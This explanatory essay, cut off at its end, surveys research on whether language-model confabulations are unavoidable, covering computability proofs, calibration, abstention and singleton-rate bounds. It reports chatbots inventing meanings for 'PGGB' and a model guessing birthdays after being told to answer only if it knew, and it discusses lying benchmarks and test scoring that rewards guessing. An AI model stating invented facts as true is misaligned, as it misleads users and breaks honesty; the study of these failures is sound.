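# Are Confabulations in Language Models Unavoidable or a Product of Training?

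## What a confabulation is and what "unavoidable" can mean

A confabulation is a specific, plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give three examples in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered that one of the most common meanings is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, though its initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none had searched the web. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing many genomes at once, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues describe in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024).

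A reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing, or asked where the abbreviation came from. Researchers disagree about why language models so often do neither. Some have proved theorems that imply certain errors of this kind must occur. Others attribute most of the errors to how developers train and score models, and argue that a model could answer "I don't know" instead. The disagreement is partly real and partly a result of people using the same words for different things.

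Most researchers use "hallucination" for what this definition calls "confabulation", and the two words mean the same thing unless an author distinguishes them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition that also includes misleading information.

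To count as a confabulation, a falsehood has to be specific. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been a vague but true answer.

Those three birthdays also fit a narrower sense of the word. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, under identical instructions.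 The paper's detection method, semantic entropy, relies on this variation. A wrong answer that a model gives every time is a confabulation only in the broad sense.

### What a confabulation is not

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a lie only when it differs from what the model believes and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. If the answers to such neutral questions vary, the benchmark records that the model has no belief on the matter. The PGGB question was already neutral, so nothing suggests that the answers contradicted a belief in this sense. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), however, allows lies to be either a subclass of hallucinations or a separate category, because the field has no agreed definition.

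A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training data, such as a popular misconception. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that an answer consistent with the training data is not a hallucination, even when it is false. In its example, someone asks a model at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training data end in September 2023, so it answers Tokyo, which is out of date but not invented.

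The main statistical proof, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), avoids this problem by assuming that the training data contain no errors, so any false output must be new. This leaves the proof with a limited notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true.

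Language models also make errors about documents that the user supplies. Researchers call these intrinsic or closed-domain hallucinations, and call the PGGB kind extrinsic or open-domain. A true answer can still be an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the document. In an example from Bang and colleagues, the user pastes in a text that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to that text. The answer "Paris" would be a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why errors of this kind must occur, since a system could check each output against the document and discard those that fail. The dispute about unavoidability is therefore mostly about the extrinsic kind.

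*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) lists three things any definition has to specify: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. These choices vary widely between theorems. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) count any mismatch with an ideal answer function as a hallucination, which would include an arithmetic error. Kalai and Vempala exclude arithmetic and study only arbitrary facts, meaning those that no one could work out from a rule.

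### Pretraining, post-training and abstention

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they produce a base model by training it on a huge body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Bengio and colleagues say this takes billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

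Mathematically, a base model is a probability distribution over all possible texts, and it generates text by sampling from that distribution. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will tend to continue with a date, because dates follow such words in its training text. It will do so even if Kalai's birthday never appeared there.

Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, as with a maths problem that has a known solution. A theorem about base models does not necessarily hold after post-training, and several of the arguments over unavoidability depend on whether it does.

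Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. Coverage is the share of questions to which a system gives a definite answer. A language model can abstain, because "I don't know" is a text like any other and the model can assign it a high probability. A system that always abstains has zero coverage and makes no errors.

### Two kinds of calibration

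Both camps appeal to calibration, and the word stands for two different properties.

Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a model is of its answers and how often they are right. The usual illustration, which goes back to the statistician Dawid in 1982, is a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model can still make errors. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. It is calibrated if about 90 of the more confident answers and about 60 of the others are right, which leaves about 50 errors.

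Distributional calibration is the match between the probabilities with which a model generates texts and how often those texts occur in the source of its training data. It has nothing to do with stated confidence. The following invented example uses sentences about who ate what, where and when, as Kalai and Vempala do. Suppose a model generates each of 1,000 different lunch sentences with probability 1 in 10,000, so that together they make up 10% of its output. The model is calibrated at this level of probability if the same 1,000 sentences also make up about 10% of the source, even if the probabilities of individual sentences differ. If 500 of them are true and occur in the source with probability 2 in 10,000 each, while the other 500 are false and never occur, the totals agree. The model is then calibrated at this level, although half of what it generates from this group is false.

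Neither property measures confabulation directly. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases for confidence calibration. A model that gets every answer wrong and assigns each 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that gets every answer right and assigns each 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates.

The two properties can even conflict. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs confidence calibration, a good estimate of its own chance of being right. But if it cannot tell the true lunch sentences from the false ones, it can avoid the errors only by withholding all 1,000, and then its output no longer matches the source. It therefore matters which property a published result measures. The well-known calibration curves for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala caution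 that such a test does not measure the generative calibration in their theorem.

### Two ways of counting errors

Suppose that two models face the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9/100 = 9% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Model B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 14/100 = 14% | 14/70 = 20% |

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions. The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it shows how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, uses this formula and also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. Model A has the lower error rate because it has more of the answers, but it almost always guesses when it lacks one.

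A model can have a hallucination rate of 90% even when most of its answers are right. For example, 90 of Model A's 99 answers were right.

Sources also differ on what "hallucination rate" means. In the Nature paper with the PGGB example, Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, as does OpenAI in its post. The post compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Their error rates are therefore 75% and 26%, but their hallucination rates under the formula in the table are about 99% and 33%. The theorems often involve no questions, and in those cases the error rate is the probability that a text drawn from the model is false.

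### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

The weakest claim is that every model errs on at least one input. Even infinitely many such inputs may matter little. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users might never type one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of inputs can have a total probability arbitrarily close to zero.

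A stronger claim is that every model errs at a noticeable rate on ordinary questions. Because this claim is about probabilities, it depends on what people ask as well as on the model. Kalai and Vempala note that any model which gives every text some positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability, and that the important question is how large that probability is. The claim could hold for base models but not for the assistants that developers make from them.

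The most important question for the "I don't know" proposal is whether a model must err even if it may abstain. Strictly speaking, it need not. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3+8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything it can't look up or calculate. It never hallucinates, but it would make a poor general assistant. The question worth debating is therefore whether a model must err if it is to answer a useful share of what people ask.

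Whether abstaining counts as an error depends on the definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable outputs for each input, and Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as valid. A model that often says "I don't know" could therefore hallucinate constantly under the first definition but never under the last.

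The main views, then, defend different claims:

- Xu and colleagues hold that for every computable model there is some computable ground truth on which it errs, and on infinitely many inputs.
- Suzuki and colleagues accept a result of that kind and hold that enough good training data, with a suitable algorithm, can make the errors negligibly rare.
- Kalai and Vempala hold that a distributionally calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. They also write that this does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it at some cost in calibration.
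- Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), as Kalai and colleagues summarise them, hold that for broad classes of languages a model which generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range. A related argument starts from limited memory, which Kalai and Vempala also mention as a possible cause.
- Kalai and colleagues hold that confabulation persists after post-training largely because the dominant tests reward guessing, and OpenAI's post calls hallucinations avoidable on the ground that models "can abstain when uncertain".

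## The argument from computability

The most general impossibility proof, by Xu and colleagues, assumes little more than that a language model is a computer program. They use a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They construct, for any model, a set of correct answers that the model cannot match, regardless of its architecture, its training data or the wording of the prompt.

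### The formal world

Nobody has a formal definition of truth for ordinary language, so Xu and colleagues replace truth with a function, f. For every input string s, f(s) is the one correct output, and the set of all pairs (s, f(s)) is the "formal world" of f. They also require f to be computable, which means that some program works out f(s) for any s in a finite number of steps, so every correct answer in this world is knowable.

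A model is a computable function too. It takes any string and returns a string after finitely many steps, and the model's size and speed are unlimited. The developer trains it on as many correct pairs (s₀, f(s₀)), (s₁, f(s₁)) and so on as they like, and hⱼ denotes the model after j of these pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, for every j, there is a string s for which hⱼ(s) ≠ f(s).

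By this definition it takes very little to hallucinate, since one wrong output among infinitely many is enough.

### The diagonal construction

The proof starts from a list of models that a program could write out one after another. Today's models all fit on such a list because they run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Each model has a version for each amount of training, and Xu and colleagues merge all versions of all models into a single list, m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on. They also list the possible inputs.

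They then build f one input at a time. They choose f(s₀) to differ from m₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) to differ from m₁'s answer to s₁, and so on down the list. Every version is then wrong about at least the input that shares its number. A program can calculate f, because it can generate the list and run each model on the matching input.

The table shows this for four invented models and four questions. The diagonal answers are in bold, and "something else" means the bold answer plus one.

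| | 1+1? | 2+3? | 3×3? | 10−4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₀ | **2** | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| m₁ | 2 | **5** | 6 | 6 |
| m₂ | 3 | 5 | **9** | 7 |
| m₃ | 2 | 4 | 9 | **6** |
| f, at least one error per model | 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| f, errors without end | 3 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Under the upper version of f, m₀ gets every answer wrong, even though its arithmetic is perfect. The model m₂, which answers 3 for 1+1, gets two out of four right. This f is a ground truth chosen to contradict the models rather than to match arithmetic, and the proof requires only that such a function exists.

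To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues make f differ at each step from the answers of all the models reached so far. In the table, f is now one more than the largest of those answers. This changes only the last column, where the four models answer 6, 6, 7 and 6, so f gives 8 and m₂ no longer matches it by luck. Each model is now wrong about the question with its own number and about every later one.

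The numbering keeps the construction from being circular, even though the trained versions and f depend on each other. A version trained on j examples always appears at place j or later on the list, so all its training examples are already fixed by the time the construction reaches it.

### What follows for real models

For any list of models that a program can write out, there is one f on which every model on the list fails. The result for computable models in general is weaker. Each model fails on some f, but a different model may need a different f. No single computable f works for all of them, because a program that computes f is itself a model that never errs about f. Suzuki and colleagues construct one f on which every computable model errs infinitely often, but for the same reason no program can compute that f.

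The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that any model errs about the actual world. To apply it there, Xu and colleagues treat the formal world as part of the real one and consider models that people use as general problem solvers, which would have to handle any computable f.

A more direct argument goes back to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some wrong. Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that this impossibility is a standard result when the model is forced to answer. The result doesn't depend on a contrived truth, since whether a program stops is an ordinary fact about it.

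Xu and colleagues also looked for concrete tasks, such as listing every string of a given length made of the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model that runs in polynomial time must fail at some length. In tests of models from 2023 and 2024, two versions of GPT-4 succeeded up to length six and failed at seven, while a Llama 2 model got no further than two. The polynomial-time limit can't explain these failures, because even at length seven the full answer is only 128 strings, or 896 characters, which a very simple program can print.

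The theorem gives no information about how often errors occur. Suppose that users ask s₀ half of the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. The construction guarantees that m₂₀ is wrong about s₂₀ and every later question, but those infinitely many questions together come up less than once in a million times. The model m₀ is guaranteed to be wrong every time. The two guarantees differ only because of the models' places on an arbitrary list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless concludes from errors on infinitely many inputs that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow if "pervasive" means frequent.

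### Extensions to other stages and to random answers

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, extend the claim to every stage of a model's operation: training data, fact recall, interpretation of the request, text generation and any later fact-checking. They argue that each stage has a non-zero probability of producing "structural hallucinations", mostly by relating the stage to the halting problem or to the similar problem of deciding whether a program accepts a given input.

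Undecidability is too weak to support this. It means that no program gets every case right, but a program might still get all the cases that matter right and abstain on the others. Banerjee and colleagues also argue that a model cannot predict when its output will end, and that it can therefore generate anything, including falsehoods. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. In their argument about training data, they also count some true statements as hallucinations. For example, if a model states that there are facts outside its training data, they classify the statement as a hallucination even if it is true, because nothing in the data can verify it.

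*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the diagonal argument to models that choose their answers at random. For the question that has the same number as the model, it counts the model's most probable answer as wrong and every other answer as correct. The model then errs with a probability of at least one divided by the number of possible outputs, a lower bound that can be extremely small. The paper adds a version based on the halting problem and another based on limited capacity.

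Wang and colleagues also prove a result they call an oracle escape. They describe a set of correct answers on which every ordinary model fails, while a model that can consult an oracle, an outside source that is always right, never fails. They offer this as a theory of why retrieval from outside sources works. However, their proof defines the correct answers as whatever the oracle returns, and the successful model repeats them. A search engine can return a false or irrelevant page, so the guarantee doesn't apply to real retrieval.

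### The objection from "I don't know"

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that "I don't know" counts as an error in the formal world. A model can respond to an unsolvable problem by saying that it cannot solve it, and it seems wrong to call that a hallucination. The paper gives the example of an adversarial tester who asks for 1+1 and changes the correct answer after every reply. When the model answers "I don't know", the tester marks that wrong too. Any system would fail under these conditions, so the failure hardly seems to reveal a defect of language models.

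Xu and colleagues anticipate part of this. They grant that a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, the diagonal construction can supply an f that contradicts the answer. This is correct, though it again shows only that some possible truth would make the model wrong. A calculator that gives 42 for 17+25 would also be wrong in a formal world where the right answer is 43, but nobody would distrust it for that reason.

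A better reply would be to hold the truth fixed and ask how much a system can answer if it never errs. Such a system has to compute when to abstain. *Two Mathematical Perspectives on AI Hallucinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another impossibility paper, which concludes that a trustworthy AI must implicitly compute an "I don't know" function. Imamura proves a limit on how well any program can compute such a function.

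### The trade-off between errors and coverage

Imamura considers systems that reply Yes, No or Abstain to questions of the form "Is x in A?". Here A is a fixed set of numbers, which can stand for programs, sentences or anything else that people can write down. A hallucination is a No when x is in A, or a Yes when it isn't. Abstain never counts as one. Two definitions follow:

- A system is sound if it never hallucinates on these questions.
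- A system covers a set D if it answers Yes or No for every x in D.

What matters is how much a sound system can cover.

The proof relies on separation. Given two sets A and B with no members in common, a third set separates A from B if it contains all of A and none of B. If a system answers Yes for every member of A and No for every member of B, then the set of all x for which it answers Yes separates A from B, whatever the system does with the remaining numbers. If the system is a program that always finishes, this set is computable, because we can find out whether x belongs to it by running the program and checking whether the answer is Yes.

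Some pairs of disjoint sets, A and B, are computably inseparable, meaning that no computable set contains all of A and none of B, even though programs can list the members of each. A program that always finished and correctly classified every member of A and B would provide such a computable set. Any program that always finishes must therefore answer wrongly or abstain on some member of A or B, and a sound one must abstain.

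Imamura takes the existence of inseparable pairs from the textbooks. A standard example shows why abstaining doesn't help. Let A contain every program that prints "no" when it receives its own code as input, and let B contain every program that prints "yes". Suppose that some system always finishes and correctly answers "Does this program print 'no' on its own code?" for everything in A and B, and does as it likes elsewhere. Write a program P that passes its input to this system, prints "yes" if the system answers Yes, and prints "no" if the system answers No or abstains. Then run P on its own code:

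- If P prints "yes", it belongs to B. The system must then have answered No, in which case P would have printed "no".
- If P prints "no", it belongs to A. The system must then have answered Yes, in which case P would have printed "yes".

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such system exists. The proof uses the diagonal method again, but the questions now have a fixed meaning, and every computable system fails on the same pair of sets. This is the stronger order of quantifiers, which the theorem about all computable models lacked.

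### Provable and refutable sentences

Imamura's own example, from logic, uses a consistent formal theory whose axioms a program can list and which is strong enough for Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. One such theory is Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A is the set of sentences that the theory proves, and B is the set of sentences that it refutes, meaning that it proves their negations. No sentence is in both sets, because the theory is consistent. A program can list each set by working through all possible proofs. Raymond Smullyan showed in 1958 that the two sets are computably inseparable, so no program that always finishes can answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one.

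A long enough search would find a proof or a disproof of each of these sentences. Other sentences have neither, and on those the search never ends. A system that must always reply therefore has to stop searching at some point, and any rule for stopping will end the search too early on at least one sentence that does have a proof or disproof.

This limit does not apply to a system that may run forever. Such a system can search for a proof and a disproof at the same time and will be right about everything in A and B, but it will never answer the remaining questions. Imamura shows that even such a system cannot cover some more complex pairs of sets without error.

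Decidable theories don't have this problem, because for each one some algorithm answers every question that the theory settles. Examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the theory of real closed fields, which describes the algebra of the real numbers. But the algorithm may take too long to run. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which even exponential-time models must fail, since deciding a statement of length n can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some positive constant c. A model with limited time would therefore sometimes have to abstain here too, even though an algorithm could eventually find the answer.

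The trade-off answers the "I don't know" objection for some kinds of question, but it doesn't show how much coverage a sound system has to give up. A program that looked for proofs of up to a million lines and abstained when it found none would be sound, and it might still answer everything its users ask. Imamura presents the theorem as a worst-case result, not an estimate of error rates. The theorem also doesn't apply to the meaning of "PGGB", because a program can store any finite list of abbreviations, so a limit of computability did not cause three chatbots to invent expansions for it.

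### How much the errors matter in practice

Suzuki and colleagues make this point more generally. Their setting is as unfavourable as the diagonal argument's, because the truth may be any assignment of acceptable outputs to inputs, computable or not. They add a probability distribution over inputs and ask how likely a model is to err on an input drawn from it. They prove that a single training procedure, given enough good data, can push this probability below any target, for any truth and any distribution. The procedure can still fail if the training sample is unlucky, but enough good data makes the chance of failure as small as desired.

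The procedure memorises every training pair, returns the stored answer when it meets a familiar input, and returns an empty string otherwise. Very long inputs are rare, so the proof can ignore those beyond some length. There are only finitely many shorter inputs, and a large enough sample will contain all of them except some that rarely occur. The full set of correct answers needn't be computable, because the procedure copies only a finite part of it.

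Suppose inputs use an alphabet of 27 characters and 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters. To get the error probability below 1% with 99% confidence, the bound in the proof requires more than 10³⁴ examples, while pretraining uses billions or trillions. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the number of examples must grow exponentially for any procedure that makes no assumptions about the truth or the inputs. They don't regard such figures as a requirement for real models, which can exploit the structure of language.

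The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The inputs in training and in use are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The data are sufficient. To know in advance how much is sufficient, one also needs some information about how long inputs tend to be.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations that cause trouble in practice are due to the data or the algorithm, not to the limit proved by the diagonal argument. Their proof supports ruling out that limit as the cause. But it doesn't show that any practical method reaches a low error rate, because it analyses only a lookup table.

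Bowen Xu accepts the result for what Xu calls a closed world, where future questions resemble the training data, but denies that a general intelligence operates in one. In an open world, time, space and the range of tasks are unbounded, and past experience can't guarantee anything about the next case. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that has been fed every morning and still expects food on the day it is slaughtered. Many rules fit the same training examples but disagree about a new one, and the examples don't determine which rule is right. A second model checking the first model's answers would face the same difficulty.

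In Bowen Xu's view, developers can correct errors in which a model contradicts a fact in its own training data, but false generalisation to new cases is inevitable. A model could avoid false generalisation by abstaining whenever a case is new, but Xu rejects this as useless because a system that has learned that 1+1=2 and x×2=x+x should be able to work out 1×2.

The open-world argument depends on two assumptions, that the distribution of questions is not fixed and that the system must answer questions beyond its records. Given these, it shows that nobody can guarantee freedom from error, which is a much weaker result than a minimum error rate. The argument also covers less than its name suggests, because it excludes errors caused by facts changing after training, the most familiar way in which the world departs from the training data. If a model names a capital city that was correct centuries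 ago, for example, Bowen Xu classes the answer as outdated knowledge, not as a hallucination.

The two positions are compatible, and which one applies depends on how the model is used. A system that answers a stable set of routine questions receives them from a nearly fixed distribution, and its developers may be able to collect most of the answers. A general assistant constantly receives questions that no one has asked before. But even with a fixed distribution, developers have far less data than the memoriser needs, and many facts appear only once in that data. How often a model must err under those conditions is a statistical question that can't be settled using computability theory.

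## Why a model fitted to text must invent some facts

Suppose a corpus consists of ten sentences, each stating someone's birthday. Four are about Ada, three about Ben, and one each about Chloe, Dan and Eve. How likely is an eleventh sentence from the same source to be about someone new?

The corpus has no birthdays for the people it omits, but we can use it to estimate how much is missing. If we remove one of the ten sentences at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that it is about Chloe, Dan or Eve, who each appear only once. The removed sentence would then be new to someone who had read only the other nine. This 3 in 10 is the singleton rate, the share of sentences whose fact appears exactly once. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the singleton rate estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example will be one the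 sample lacks.

The estimate is accurate for large samples. With a million independent examples, it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value with 99% confidence, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues adapt from earlier work.

The singleton rate is a share of sentences, not of people. Three of the five people in the toy corpus appear once, but the singleton rate is 30%, because their sentences make up 30% of the corpus. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, however large the dataset grows. A bigger corpus can still lower the singleton rate, because common items make up a growing share of the data. But developers also remove duplicate documents from their corpora, which raises the rate.

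### The bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala turn the missing mass into a minimum error rate for a model that generates statements without a prompt. They make three main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a fixed source. Each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true.
- Facts are sparse, so plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
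- The unseen statements are all alike. Given the training data, each is equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected probability in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

With n training documents, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration here is a failure of distributional calibration. It is measured by grouping statements by the probability the model gives them, averaging the source's probabilities within each group, and taking the distance between those averages and the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

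The bound holds because the source gives unseen statements a total probability close to the singleton rate, and a calibrated model must give them nearly the same total. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and true ones are rare, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once in the training data, about half of the lunch posts that a calibrated model generates will be false.

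The third term on the right limits where the bound is useful. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays this term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is almost uninformative. The bound is useful for lunches because there are so many possible combinations of person, food, place and date.

Kalai and Vempala also relax the regularity assumption. They let an unseen statement be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the sparsity term by r. If many people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound no longer guarantees any invented facts. This is appropriate, since a model could learn such habits and make up fewer false statements about lunch.

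No one can improve the bound much, because a simple calibrated model comes close to it. This model memorises the training facts and outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorised fact the rest of the time. It errs no more often than the singleton rate, though it would be useless as a language model.

### Generating and judging

This first result doesn't cover prompts or abstention. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid text with the task of recognising it.

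Take a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A classifier has to decide whether a given text is valid. Half of its test cases come from the source of the training data, which by assumption contains no errors, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It accepts a text if its probability of generating the text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects the text otherwise. For every model,

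err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv (short for "is it valid?") is the share of test cases it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the texts it accepts and the total that the source assigns to those texts.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately:

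- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts it only if it generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as they add to err_iiv.
- **Rejecting a valid text.** A valid text makes up half as much of the test as it does of the source. Twice the share of these mistakes is therefore the total probability, P, that the source gives to rejected texts. The model's own total for rejected texts is within δ of P. Valid texts can account for very little of it, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least P − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

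Adding the two parts gives the bound.

An invented example shows what δ does. Suppose a source mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. None of the other 200 people was born on 1 January. The table compares three things the model could do about their birthdays.

| Treatment of the 200 unknown people | err | 2·err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
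| Spread the probability evenly over all 365 dates | 19.9% | 20% | 0 | 19.7% |
| Always state 1 January | 20% | 20% | 20% | none |
| Never mention them | 0% | 20% | 20% | none |

The first model is calibrated, and the theorem predicts its error rate almost exactly. The last model never errs, but its δ is 20%. The model that always states 1 January has the same δ and is wrong about all 200 people. A model with no errors must therefore be miscalibrated whenever it misclassifies many texts, but miscalibration alone does not reduce errors.

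### Why pretraining favours calibration

Developers pretrain models to minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) over texts x from the source, where q(x) is the model's probability for x. The silent model in the last row has infinite loss because it gives true sentences a probability of zero.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general argument. Multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the accepted texts have total probability a under the model and b under the source, the loss changes by

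log(1 − a + s·a) − b·log s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is a − b, and δ is the absolute value of that difference. If δ isn't zero, slightly raising or lowering s would reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This argument assumes that the model can make such an adjustment, at least approximately.

A small δ is a modest requirement, since a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without having learned anything. Developers can also estimate δ by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it.

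Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data isn't enough to solve the problem, according to Kalai and colleagues, whose analysis already allows for many abstentions in the data. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its source does, but the people who wrote the source abstained when they lacked an answer, not when the model would lack one. Obituaries, for example, give dates of birth without hedging, so a model imitating them will do the same, whether or not it has learned the date.

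### Arbitrary facts

To get a number out of the general inequality, one has to know how badly the model classifies. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for facts with no pattern at all. In their model, each question has a single correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list and independently of every other answer. The source gives this answer with some fixed probability and abstains otherwise. The singleton rate, sr, is now the share of the N training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model for which

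err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The training data contain nothing about an unseen person's birthday, so training would have produced the same model whatever the birthday was. The proof can therefore treat the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for this person. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts a random wrong date with probability k/365 on average. True and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the expected error rate for this person is one half, whatever k is. Because the classifier does no better than chance on unseen people, twice its overall error rate is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

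For birthdays, m is 364. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and a calibrated model (δ = 0), the bounds are as follows:

| Training examples | Lower bound for every calibrated model | Upper bound for the best known construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For a million examples, the lower bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118, or about 0.08. The 0.118 is a correction needed for the 99% guarantee, and it shrinks to 0.005 for a billion examples. For 100,000 examples it exceeds 0.2, so the bound is negative and the theorem is uninformative.

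One perfectly calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. It memorises every answer in the training data, abstains exactly as often as the source does, and otherwise picks an answer to an unseen question at random. For large N, this upper bound is close to the lower bound, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve on arbitrary facts.

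Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the theorem, however, the 20% is a share of training examples, and the error rate weights each question by how often it comes up in the source of the training data. A base model could be wrong about most people who appear once or never in its training data and still have an overall error rate of 20%, because so many questions are about famous people.

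### Tests on small models

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so researchers have tested the theory on models they train themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 records drawn with repetition, and varied how unevenly the records were repeated to control how many appeared only once.

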